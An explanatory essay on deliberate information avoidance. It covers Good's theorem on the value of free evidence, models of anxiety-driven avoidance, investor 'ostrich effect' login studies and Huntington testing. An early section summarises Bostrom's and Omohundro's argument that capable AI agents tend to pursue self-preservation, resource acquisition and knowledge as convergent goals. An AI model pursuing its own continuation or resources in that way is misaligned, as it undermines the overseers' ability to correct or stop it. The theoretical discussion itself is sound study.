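# Deliberate information avoidance and the claim that capable agents seek knowledge

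## Why free information is thought to be worth having, and what counts as avoiding it

Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something that one knows to be available, for reasons other than the expense or effort of finding out. Economists and psychologists study it in people who turn down medical tests, stop checking their investment accounts or prefer not to find out whom their choices harm. It also bears on some theorists' prediction that capable AI agents with almost any goal will seek knowledge, because knowledge helps them choose well.

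James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, is a well-known case. The sequencing company 454 chose him as the first person whose genome it would read with its new technique. According to MIT Technology Review (2007), he asked the company early in the project to delete his result for apoE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Watson had watched his grandmother die of Alzheimer's. In KALW's *Scientists See Upside And Downside Of Sequencing Their Own Genes* (2012), he pointed out that nobody can prevent the disease, "so why would you want to know?" He let the company tell him and the public everything else, and some of it helped him. He learned that his genes make him unusually sensitive to beta blockers, the blood-pressure drugs that had been putting him to sleep, and he then took them only once a week.

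Watson's reason does not fully explain why he wanted his apoE result deleted. If a result is useless, a person has no reason to seek it, but also no reason to delete it. Someone who cared about information only for its uses would have left the result in the file with the rest.

### Knowledge as a means to almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the prediction that capable agents seek knowledge its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He separates an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate the digits of pi. On this view, we can't assume that such a machine has human values such as scientific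 curiosity, so if it seeks knowledge, it must do so because knowledge is useful to it.

Bostrom argues that agents with quite different final goals will probably pursue some of the same means, because those means serve a very wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. These are convergent instrumental goals. They include acquiring resources and staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can rarely do much for its goal. Bostrom discusses knowledge under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, which makes it likelier to achieve its final goals, whatever they are. For similar reasons, he writes, agents will tend to "instrumentally value many kinds of information". The claim allows for exceptions and does not cover every kind of information.

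Bostrom credits the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His summary of these "drives" covers self-improvement, protecting the system's own goals, self-protection and acquiring resources. It doesn't list knowledge separately, and the closest entry is a drive in goal-seeking systems to model their own operation. Bostrom likes the word "drive" for its brevity but thinks it is misleading because it suggests an urge like the ones people feel. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom's agents want information for the same kind of reason.

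Bostrom qualifies the claim. An agent may have no use for a given piece of knowledge, and so no general reason to want it. Even incoherent beliefs can be harmless. If an agent's probabilities do not add up, a clever bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but an agent that never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, loses little. An agent that can consult reliable experts may not care about knowing things itself. An agent may also prefer to have less knowledge when knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, or space to store and process. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

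Bostrom gives two further reasons an agent may prefer ignorance even when information is free. It may have "final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts". Other agents may also give it a reason, because not knowing something can help it keep a commitment or make a desired impression, or because they have wishes about what it knows. Bostrom adds that all these reasons often apply to humans, and that "we might intrinsically value certain kinds of ignorance". He is most confident about an agent with nearly unlimited goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. He argues that such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind.

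In a footnote, Bostrom defines the instrumental value of a piece of information as the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. This value is never negative, and it is zero if the information will never affect any decision. But Bostrom warns that the formal model rests on idealizations that are "often invalid in the real world". The two he names are that knowledge has no final value and that agents are not transparent to one another.

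### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good showed in a three-page note published in 1967 that the value of free evidence can never be negative. An agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle of the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should anyone prefer to base a bet on the second?

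A hypothetical medical case illustrates the answer. A person has a 0.3 chance of being ill. Going without treatment is worth 0 to her if she is ill and 100 if she is well. Treatment is worth 60 if she is ill and, because of its side effects, only 80 if she is well. A free test would tell her for certain whether she is ill. Each cell in the table below is the chance of a test result multiplied by the value of the act given that result.

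| | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test would show illness (0.3) | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| Test would show health (0.7) | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Total | 74 | 70 |

If she decides without the test, she has to choose one column for both rows, and the better one is treatment, worth 74. If she takes the test first, she can choose the better cell in each row, which is treatment if she is ill and no treatment if she is well. That comes to 18 + 70 = 88, so the information is worth 88 − 74 = 14.

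The proof carries this over to any number of acts and results. Let the agent give probability $P(H_i)$ to each hypothesis $H_i$ about the world, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true. The possible results of the observation are $E_1, \dots, E_t$, and exactly one of them will occur. Define

$$g(k,j) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Each cell in the table has this form, which gives the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is $E_k$.

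1. An agent that chooses without looking must settle on one act for all results. The expected utility of act $A_j$ is the sum of its cells, $\sum_k g(k,j)$, and the agent takes the act with the largest sum. Its expected utility is $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$, the maximum of the sums.

2. An agent that looks first, and sees $E_k$, changes its probability for each hypothesis to $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ and takes the act that is best by the new probabilities. To value this plan in advance, multiply the worth of the best act after each result by the chance of that result, and add up. By Bayes's theorem $P(E_k)\,P(H_i \mid E_k)$ equals $P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)$, so each term is simply the best cell in row $k$. The plan is worth $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$, the sum of the maxima.

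3. Call the act that wins in step 1 $A^*$. In every row, the best cell is at least as large as the cell for $A^*$, because $A^*$ is one of the acts to choose from. Adding up the rows gives

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

The two sides are equal only if $A^*$ would still be among the best acts after every possible result. Otherwise looking is strictly better. An agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking, so looking only adds options.

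Ramsey (1990) had already proved the theorem in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s that a journal published sixty years after his death. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, included a form of the theorem in a 1954 book.

All of this concerns expectations, so a particular observation can still turn out badly. Doctors first read Watson's genome as showing a terminal illness that should already have killed him, then realized they had misread it. The theorem allows for such errors, provided the agent accounts for how often such results are wrong.

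The proof needs more than arithmetic, however. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out conditions that Good left implicit, and together with the requirement of zero cost they come to four:

- The observation is free in every respect. It must cost no money, time or effort, and the agent must also be no better or worse off for the mere fact of knowing.
- The agent updates by conditional probability: after seeing $E_k$, its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability given $E_k$. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to plant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.
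- The agent will choose well afterwards, and is sure of this beforehand. A compulsive loser who learns the truth and then picks the worst act gains nothing by learning.
- Looking does not change the facts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure of it by lighting the match.

Skyrms also notes that the theorem can fail in evidential decision theory, which values an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, not only those it causes.

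"Free" means more than that the test costs nothing. Michael Snyder, who chaired the genetics department at Stanford University, sequenced his own genome and found a raised risk of type 2 diabetes, though he was not overweight and had no family history of it. He had a colleague monitor his blood sugar, which rose to diabetic levels within months. By changing his diet and exercising more, he brought it back to normal in about half a year. Good's theorem describes this kind of gain. But when Snyder's wife tried to increase his life insurance, the known risk had made it "prohibitively expensive", he told KALW. United States law barred health insurers and employers, but not life insurers, from using genetic results against people. The knowledge had a cost because other people could see it, so Bostrom's second idealization failed.

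### When the news itself hurts

In the table, each outcome depends only on whether the person is ill and what she does about it. Her beliefs affect how well off she is only through her choice. Economists who drop this restriction speak of belief-based utility, the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from anything the person does because of it. Much of it consists of anticipatory feelings, the hope, dread or anxiety people feel now about what may happen later.

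Suppose the person in the example suffers distress that depends on how likely she thinks she is to be ill. The distress is 10 when she puts the chance at 0.3, 100 when she is certain she is ill, and 0 when she is certain she is healthy. Without the test she has 74 − 10 = 64. With the test she has the 88 from better decisions, minus expected distress of 0.3 × 100 = 30, which leaves 58, so she declines the test.

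She has not miscalculated. The test would still improve her treatment by 14 units, and she gives up that benefit in order not to know the result. The test would become the better choice only if the benefit exceeded 20 units.

Write $D(p)$ for the distress of someone who thinks the chance of illness is $p$, and $V$ for the instrumental value of the test. The person declines when

$$E\big(D(p_{\text{after}})\big) - D(p_{\text{now}}) > V,$$

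that is, when the news would raise her distress, on average, by more than it would improve her decisions. In the example the average distress after the test is 30 and the distress now is 10, so a rise of 20 outweighs a gain of 14.

Someone who fears bad news might also hear good news, so fear alone doesn't mean she will do better not to look. Before she looks, the average of the beliefs she may end up with, weighted by their probabilities, equals the belief she has now. A 0.3 chance of becoming certain she is ill and a 0.7 chance of becoming certain she is healthy average out at exactly 0.3. So if distress rose in a straight line with the chance of illness, it would be 30 before the test and average 30 afterwards, and she would take the test for the sake of the 14 units. Her distress gives her a reason to avoid the test only if it stays low while illness is just a possibility and climbs steeply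 as illness becomes certain. If her distress instead shot up at the first suspicion and then levelled off, the test would come mostly as a relief. For example, if a 0.3 chance of illness already caused her 60 units of distress, she would have a total of 14 without the test and 58 with it.

With the other numbers unchanged, she refuses the test if her present distress is below 16. Between 16 and 30 she takes it, even though she expects it to make her feel worse on balance. So a refusal depends on how distressed she already is as well as on how terrible the bad news would be, because a person who already lives with most of the dread has little peace of mind left to protect.

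Ramsey drew a diagram that can show both forces. He plotted the expected value of the best available act against the probability of the uncertain proposition, and proved that, under his assumptions, the curve bends upward like a hanging chain. A straight line between two points on the curve therefore lies above it, and the gap is the expected gain from finding out. Before counting distress, the curve for the person in the example is at 100 when illness is impossible, 74 when its probability is 0.3, and 60 when it is certain. The straight line between the ends is at 88 when the probability is 0.3, which is above the curve. Subtracting her distress changes the three values to 100, 64 and −40. The curve now bends downward, and the line is at 58 when the probability is 0.3, which is below the curve, so she can expect to be worse off if she finds out.

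Botond Kőszegi, an economist, worked out a model of this kind for patients. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, lets a patient's present utility $u$ depend on the health she expects to have later, given what she knows and the treatment she will choose. The model counts good feelings instead of distress, so the shapes turn over: a patient whose $u$ is concave, meaning that she loses more from bad news than she gains from equally large good news, is "information-averse". She turns down a free diagnosis $s$ when

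$$u\big(E(s)\big) - E\big(u(s)\big) > u\big(E(s)\big) - u\big(E(s - l(s,t^*))\big).$$

Here $s$ is also the best health that the diagnosis allows, $t^*$ is the treatment she would choose without knowing the diagnosis, and $l(s,t^*)$ is the health she loses if that treatment does not fit it. The left side is her aversion to the information, and the right side is what she would gain from better treatment.

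The model also limits avoidance. If treatment can restore full health whatever the diagnosis, no diagnosis is bad news, and the patient always finds out. If treating herself blindly would leave her in worse health on average than the worst diagnosis with proper care, she finds out however frightened she is. She also has no reason to neglect precautions that require no news about herself, such as sunscreen. And when the news can move her beliefs only slightly, she will almost always take it, because nearly any curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch. This last result contrasts with the standard account, in which a patient has more reason to see a doctor the more serious the problem may be. In Kőszegi's model, anxiety keeps her away only when the problem may be serious.

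A person who refuses a complete answer might still accept a partial one. Imagine a cruder test in the worked example, which clears half of the healthy people for certain and gives everyone else an unclear result. The person has a 0.35 chance of being cleared. If she is not, her chance of illness rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, and she takes the treatment. With this test, her decisions are worth 81 on average. If a 0.46 chance of illness causes 20 units of distress, her expected distress is 13, which leaves 68, more than she gets from the full test or from no test. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, find a similar design in a more general model. The best test for the patients they model gives no false negatives but allows some false positives, so patients can be certain of good news and still have some hope after bad news. Kőszegi, however, found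 that under certain regularity conditions an anxious patient goes to the best doctor or to none. Whether a partial answer helps seems to depend on the details of the person's feelings and on which partial answers are available.

*Information Avoidance*, a research review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), points out that this kind of explanation predicts too much avoidance. If utility depends on beliefs and is concave, people should avoid all information that has no practical use, and they plainly do not. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants paid to learn facts even though the same option was best whatever the facts were, so curiosity seems to be a separate motive. The review also reports an objection from Eliaz and Spiegler. When theorists build anticipatory feelings into expected utility in the usual way, a person's dislike of information does not depend on what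 she already believes, whereas real people avoid information more when they suspect the worst. The distress curve therefore shows how a consistent person can refuse free and useful news, but it does not establish that any particular refusal came about in this way.

### What counts as avoidance

Most failures to learn something have nothing to do with fear, so Golman and colleagues set two conditions for what they call active information avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and she must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. For example, a person avoids a letter if she knows it has arrived and leaves it unopened, even though she can't tell what it says.

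She may even know roughly what it holds. Golman and colleagues mention the person who knows their bank account is empty but still would rather not log in and see the balance. Since the balance would tell them almost nothing new, that choice makes no sense if information matters only for decisions, but it does if looking at a fact hurts more than merely knowing it.

The condition about cost rules out two things that resemble avoidance. The first is saving money or trouble. A patient who skips an expensive test may dread the result, not want to pay, or both, and we can't tell which from the skipped test alone. The second is what economists call rational inattention. Attention is scarce, so a sensible person leaves most of the available facts unread to focus on those that matter more. Leaving something unread for that reason is not active avoidance.

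Inattention counts as avoidance when its purpose is to keep an unwelcome conclusion away. In experiments from 1967, Brock and Balloun played people recorded speeches obscured by static, which listeners could temporarily clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed it, and nonsmokers did the reverse. Pressing the button took the same effort for either speech, so a wish to save effort cannot explain the difference. It remains unclear how much the smokers were avoiding the unwelcome message and how much they were enjoying the welcome one.

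The best evidence comes from people who give something up in order not to know. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants a test for two types of herpes virus, and those who refused the result gave up ten dollars. Five percent refused for type 1, and 16 percent refused for type 2, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought was more serious. Thrift and laziness can't explain a refusal that costs money. When refusing is free, researchers have to rule out other motives one at a time, including insurance worries like those Snyder's family ran into.

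Neither condition depends on motive. A union leader who decides not to ask members whether they would accept the employer's first offer, in order to bargain harder for them, is avoiding information, and so is a patient who avoids a diagnosis out of fear. Golman and colleagues divide the reasons for avoidance into hedonic ones, which concern how it feels to know, and strategic ones, which concern what the person or someone else would do with the knowledge. Watson's request meets both conditions, and his stated reason, that he could do nothing with the result, makes a strategic motive unlikely.

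How common avoidance appears depends heavily on how it is defined. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV infection. Of those who had taken an HIV test, 18 percent had not gone back for the result. Only 23 percent of these gave fear of the result as a reason, or about 4 percent of everyone tested. Some may not have admitted to fear, so the true share could be higher, but it is probably far below 18 percent.

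Larger figures in the literature often come from a looser definition. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies from 25 countries and estimated that 30 percent of participants avoided medical information or were likely to. It counted any behavior meant to prevent or delay learning something potentially unwanted. In practice, this included people who put off seeing a doctor or did not return for test results, some of whom were surely busy, short of money or far from a clinic. The estimates rise from 24 percent for diabetes to about 40 percent for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, the two incurable brain diseases in the analysis, as one would expect if people avoid news more when they can do less about it. The Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies, though, and its margin of error runs from 2 to 81 percent.

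## Investors who check their accounts less when markets fall

The websites of banks and investment companies log each day on which a customer looks at an account. These logs are a more direct record of avoidance than surveys, which rely on what people say they avoided. Researchers can compare the days when customers looked with the news those customers had probably heard.

The term "ostrich effect" is older than these login studies. Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, used it to explain why Israeli government Treasury bills paid more than equally risky bank deposits for a long period. Savers should accept a lower return on the bills, because they can sell them at any time, while deposits tie up their money. Taxes, risk and transaction costs could not account for the gap, which widened in more uncertain times. Galai and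 Sade's explanation is that savers preferred deposits because a bill's market price gives its owner regular news about its value, while the owner of a deposit gets none. If they are right, savers gave up money to avoid that news. The evidence is indirect, though, since yields don't show whether investors checked the value of their holdings.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, gave the term its usual current meaning. Galai and Sade had described savers who would always rather hear less. Karlsson and colleagues proposed that how much people want to check their investments depends on what they already suspect, so people check sooner after good news and put it off after bad news.

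### A model of when to look

Suppose an investor hears on the radio how the stock market did. She can estimate her own return from that, but she won't know the exact figure until she logs in. Call her estimate $p$, and call the difference between the estimate and her true return $r_d$, which is zero on average. She can learn $r_d$ today at no cost, or wait until a later date when she will find out anyway. At each date, her satisfaction $u$ depends on how far her return seems to lie above or below a reference point, the level she has come to regard as normal. In the model, looking today does three things:

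- It sharpens the news. Knowing about a loss hurts more than suspecting it, and knowing about a gain is more pleasant than expecting it. Looking multiplies today's feeling by $1 + \alpha$.
- It moves the reference point. Once she has seen the figure she gets used to it, and it brings her no further pleasure or pain later. If she doesn't look, her reference point moves only part of the way, and a share $\theta$ of the expected gain or loss is left for her to feel at the later date.
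- It exposes her to risk. The exact figure may be better or worse than her estimate, and she may dislike that uncertainty in itself, as Kőszegi's information-averse patients do.

If $u(0) = 0$, looking today is worth $(1+\alpha)\,E\big(u(p + r_d)\big)$ over the two dates, and waiting is worth $u(p) + E\big(u(\theta p + r_d)\big)$. When the investor doesn't mind risk, so that $u(x) = x$, the advantage of looking comes to

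$$(\alpha - \theta)\,p.$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\theta$ be 0.2. Each cell below adds today's expected satisfaction to the later one.

| | Market up 10 | Market down 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Look today | 15 + 0 = 15 | −15 + 0 = −15 |
| Wait | 10 + 2 = 12 | −10 − 2 = −12 |

The investor checks her account after the market rises and waits after it falls. If $\theta$ were larger than $\alpha$, she would do the opposite, because an investor who never confronts a loss keeps comparing her wealth with the old, higher level and is disappointed again each time. Karlsson and colleagues compare this repeated disappointment to death by a thousand cuts.

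The model also predicts that an investor who dislikes risk will stay away when the market is flat, because $p$ is then zero and the advantage of looking, $\alpha E\big(u(r_d)\big)$, is negative for her. Karlsson and colleagues had expected investors to look more in flat markets than in sharply falling ones, but their data did not settle whether they do.

Checking her account may also help an investor trade well. Good's theorem implies that this can only count in favor of checking, so some investors will check even when they expect to dislike what they see. If trading were the only motive, investors should check about as often after falls as after rises, and most often after large moves in either direction.

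Because the multiplier $\alpha$ magnifies whatever the investor already expects, her wish to look depends on what she suspects, so Eliaz and Spiegler's objection does not apply to the model. However, the model predicts an ostrich effect only for some values of $\alpha$ and $\theta$, and Karlsson and colleagues had no separate measure of either. They infer from people's logins that $\alpha$ must be large and $\theta$ small. The logins can therefore show that the asymmetry exists, but not that this mechanism produces it. The investor in the model also only delays the news and never avoids it entirely.

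### Pension and retirement accounts

Karlsson and colleagues tested for the asymmetry with daily login totals from two institutions. One was the Swedish pension system, which lets citizens choose funds for a small part of their state pension and had 5.3 million members by 2004. Members logged in about 10,900 times a day from January 2002 to October 2004. The researchers subtracted the number of fund changes from the logins to count the visits made only to look. These visits rose by 120 to 140, a little over 1 percent of the daily average, for each additional 1 percent by which the Stockholm stock index stood above its average of the previous four days. The evidence was strong in one of their two statistical models and weak in the other.

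The effect was larger at Vanguard, an American investment company whose customers logged in about 417,000 times a day between January 2006 and June 2008. The same 1 percent market increase was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, or roughly 5 percent.

In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) obtained individual records for 1.17 million Vanguard retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. Unlike totals, these records can show which investors stay away. The researchers focused on a random 100,000 accounts whose owners received no quarterly statements by mail, because logins gave a fuller picture of when these owners checked their accounts. Over the two years, the typical owner logged in on 36 days and traded on one. Logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after the Dow Jones index fell than on the day after it rose. Falls earlier in the week and earlier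 in the month each lowered logins by about another 4 percent.

Many investors don't share this tendency. For most accounts, the link between logins and the market was too weak to classify the owner. Among the nearly 14,000 accounts with a statistically clear pattern, 79 percent of owners looked less after falls and 21 percent looked more. People who looked less after falls in 2007 tended to do so in 2008 as well (correlation 0.39), so the habit may depend partly on character. It was stronger in men, older people and those with larger balances.

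Weekends allow a sharper test, because someone who logs in on Saturday and again on Sunday sees the same prices twice and can't trade on either day. Across 92 weekends, the number of people who did this was about 3 percent higher for each additional 1 percent the Dow had gained on Friday. Sicherman and colleagues take this to mean that people go back to savor good news.

The pattern did not hold in the crash of late 2008, when many investors logged in even though the headlines gave them little reason to hope for good news. The researchers estimate that after a one-day fall of more than about 3 percent, logins were no longer below the level for a day when the market was unchanged. Such falls are rare, but they may be when an investor's decisions matter most.

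### Looking again at gains

In Karlsson and colleagues' model, investors log in to learn something new. This can't explain why an investor would log in a second time on a Sunday, when markets are closed and she has already seen her balance. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) argues that looking at good or bad news is pleasant or painful in itself, even when one already knows it, just as people display trophies they remember winning.

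Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used records from 2012 to 2016 for about 97,000 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking, a British broker. Earlier studies had compared logins with a market index, which is only a rough guide to how an investor's own shares have done. The researchers looked instead at the share each investor had bought most recently, whose price was easy to follow elsewhere. They followed investors for five days after a purchase and excluded anyone who traded again in that time. Investors were 3.7 percentage points (about 8 percent) more likely to log in if the new share had gained the day before than if it had not. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the gain or loss, the market and the investor's other holdings, the difference was 1.5 points, or about 3 percent. When markets were closed for several days, investors who had already logged in once were about 5 percent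 more likely to log in again if the share had last moved up.

An investor may have only a vague idea of a share's price before logging in, so the researchers also ran three experiments in which they told people the news first. In the first, they emailed 1,780 British investors a report on how their most valuable share had done over six months, and offered them £1 to complete a survey about it. About 26 percent of those whose share had lost value completed the survey, compared with about 31 percent of those whose share had gained. In the second, they offered some participants £2, which raised participation by only about three quarters as much as having a share that had gained. In the third, in the United States, they withheld the exact figures from some participants and promised to reveal them in the survey. This made no clear difference to how many took part, so curiosity about the figures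 seems to have mattered little.

Researchers can't assign gains and losses at random, so investors with gains may have differed from those with losses in other ways, although luck plays a large part in six months of returns. Some people may also have avoided discussing a bad investment with researchers because they were embarrassed, not because they didn't want to think about it.

If Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues are right, part of the ostrich effect is not a refusal to learn. An investor who avoids looking at a loss she already knows about learns no less about that share, though she misses anything else she would have seen in her account.

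### Bank balances

Most people know their bank balance better than the value of their shares, so one might expect little avoidance of bank accounts. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) studied 11,699 people in Iceland who used a program that shows all their bank and card accounts on one screen. The program can't make payments, so nobody logs in to carry out a transaction. The records run from 2011 to 2017 and include income, spending and overdrafts.

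Olafsson and Pagel compared each person with the same person at other times, which rules out the explanation that careful people have both more money and more logins. People logged in more when they had more cash than usual and less when they were overdrawn, and logins jumped when a balance went from negative to positive. They also logged in more on payday, though they knew the money was coming. Weekends and holidays shift the date of regular pay, and logins shifted with it, so the payment itself seems to have caused the extra logins. The patterns were the same before the company released a phone app, so phone notifications can't explain them.

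### Investors who looked more after falls

In *The Meerkat Effect* (2014), Gherzi, Egan and colleagues set out to link the ostrich effect to anxiety but did not find the effect. They followed 617 British clients of Barclays from 2004 to 2009. By their main estimate, a 1 percent rise in the British stock index was associated with about 6 percent more logins, and a 1 percent fall with about 2 percent more. They compared these investors to meerkats, which keep watch for danger. They had expected anxious people to avoid bad news most, but clients who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry, increased their weekday logins more steeply after falls.

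Much of this increase seems to come from trading. When Gherzi and colleagues left out days on which a client traded, logins rose by less than half a percent for a 1 percent fall in the market. When they also replaced the one-day return with a five-day average, clients logged in less as the market fell, a mild ostrich effect. On weekends, however, logins rose by about 3 percent for each 1 percent the market had lost on Friday, and clients were more likely to log in on both Saturday and Sunday. Some may have been preparing to trade, since they could place orders for Monday, but this result directly contradicts the American one.

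Sicherman and colleagues reply that investors have several motives, and that the desire for information can outweigh the desire to avoid it when the news is extreme. The British data include the 2008 crash, and a few extreme days can strongly affect estimates of this kind. The British clients were also unusual. The bank invited more than 19,000 people to a survey and studied the 617 who completed it. They logged in on 37 percent of trading days, while the typical Vanguard saver did so on about 5 percent of all days. In the much larger group of Barclays customers that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues studied, people who were not trading logged in more when the market had risen. The ostrich effect therefore seems to be usual among people who log in to see how they are doing, but not among active traders in a crisis.

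### Other explanations

Having less reason to trade doesn't seem to explain why people look less in falling markets. On the day after a fall, logins by Vanguard savers dropped by almost a tenth, but the number who traded did not clearly change. Most of those who stayed away would therefore have looked without trading. In the Swedish data, visits to look still had a correlation of 0.35 with the index when Karlsson and colleagues held the number of trades constant. When they held these visits constant, the correlation between trades and the index was close to zero. Some people may look to decide whether to trade and then do nothing, and login counts can't separate them from people who look for pleasure. The repeated visits during market closures are better evidence for telling these groups apart, especially in the study by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, who left out investors who traded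 when the market reopened.

Lack of time, another ordinary reason for not looking, doesn't explain why people in Iceland logged in more on payday. *What is the 'ostrich effect'*, Olafsson and Pagel's summary of their study, reports that the increase did not depend on how much people spent that day, although they did log in less on days when they spent money on time-consuming things such as restaurant meals and home improvement. Budgeting doesn't explain the increase either, because it was larger when people already had plenty of cash, and people planning a budget should log in most when money is short. Nor was the increase larger on paydays with many other transactions, as it should have been if people were checking for errors. Still, Olafsson and Pagel accept that people have mixed motives, and the leading theory of pleasure and pain from news, by Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, predicts only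 some of what they found.

If savers log in less after a fall because the news has already told them enough, the press must cover falls and rises differently, since hearing that the market rose 2 percent is just as informative as hearing that it fell 2 percent. Sicherman and colleagues counted front-page stories about the market in two leading newspapers. Each additional story was associated with about 4 percent more logins. Logins were still about 8 percent lower the day after a fall when the analysis controlled for the number of stories and expected market volatility.

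Savers who own no shares are a useful comparison because they see the same headlines as shareholders. Among the 1,707 such savers at Vanguard with a clear pattern, 67 percent looked at their accounts more after the stock market fell. Bond prices often rise when shares fall, as government bonds did in 2008, so a fall in shares may have been good news for these savers. They may also have enjoyed doing better than shareholders. Under either explanation, savers' expected feelings about their own position predict their behavior better than the amount of news does.

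### What not looking costs

James B. Stewart, a *New York Times* columnist, once wrote that, according to the rules he had followed for decades, it was time to buy shares. To buy, he would have to log in and first see the value of his portfolio. "I don't want to look now," he wrote. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their broker's records. Investors were about 10 percent more likely to trade one of their *other* shares when their latest purchase had gained than when it had lost. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the investors had logged in, so people who avoid looking at one loss seem to leave the rest of their portfolio alone as well.

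Leaving a bank account alone is usually a mistake. Olafsson and Pagel cite research by Carlin and colleagues, who found that people who watch their accounts more closely avoid financial mistakes, including penalty charges. Icelanders pay interest on overdrafts every month, so a forgotten bill or a needless purchase would cost them more at the same times that they looked at their accounts less.

For investments the answer is less clear, because many trades are bad ones. Olafsson and Pagel cite a 2000 study by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, in which individual investors who traded did worse than if they had kept the shares they held at the start of the year. The shortfall was about equal to their trading costs. Small investors also tend to sell after a fall and buy back too late. Investors who don't log in can't make that mistake. Sicherman and colleagues found that savers with the ostrich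 pattern were less likely than others to trade after falls. They suggest that this may protect savers from overreacting to short declines, which often reverse within days or weeks, but can hurt them in longer ones, which tend to continue.

Looking less often may also make people more willing to take worthwhile risks. The reason, which economists call myopic loss aversion, is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and the more often they look, the more losses they see. Someone who feels each dollar lost as much as $2.50 gained would turn down a bet that wins $200 or loses $100 with equal chances, because it is worth 100 − 125 = −25 to her. But she would accept two of these bets if she saw only the total. She would then have one chance in four of winning $400, two in four of winning $100 and one in four of losing $200, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25 to her.

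In an experiment Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published in 1997, participants could bet part of a sum of money on a gamble that was favorable on average but lost two times out of three. Those who saw every result and could change their bet each time staked about half of their money. Those who had to fix their bets for three rounds, and then saw only the combined result, staked about two thirds, so they could expect to earn more. This second group had both less information and less freedom to change their bets, so it is harder to tell which mattered. Beshears, Choi and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in a more realistic setting, showing people their returns less often did not lead them to put more money into shares. A theoretical model by Pagel, which Columbia Business School describes in *Want to Grow Your Retirement Savings* (2014), also implies that investors do better when they check less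 often, but the model doesn't establish how large the benefit is in practice.

The Vanguard savers who most avoided checking their accounts after market falls held more of their money in shares. Sicherman and colleagues can't tell how much this habit leads people to take risks. The habit weakened when a person moved money from shares into bonds, so at least part of the link arises because people's holdings affect when they check.

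These arguments support checking accounts rarely, not checking them less when markets fall. An investor who checks every day in a rising market and stops when it falls sees more good news than a fair sample would contain. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why men, who show the habit more strongly, trade with more confidence than women. The financial writer Rick Ferri and his wife, by contrast, left all their fund statements unopened for about three years, whatever the market did. He wanted to avoid reacting badly to them, explaining that "my emotions and bad judgment had hurt us in the past".

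## People at risk of Huntington disease who decline the genetic test

Most people at risk of Huntington disease never take the genetic test for it, though it can show whether a healthy 25-year-old will become severely ill in middle age. The stakes are higher than when an investor ignores an account for a month, since the investor can look later and has usually lost little.

Huntington disease gradually damages the brain, causing involuntary movements, impaired thinking and often depression or changes in personality. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients need more and more care until they die, about 20 years later. Doctors can ease some symptoms, but no approved treatment slows the disease.

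Huntington disease results from too many repeats of three DNA letters, C-A-G, in the huntingtin gene. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and one overlong copy is enough to cause the disease. A parent with one such copy passes on either that copy or the normal one, so each child has a 50 percent risk of inheriting it.

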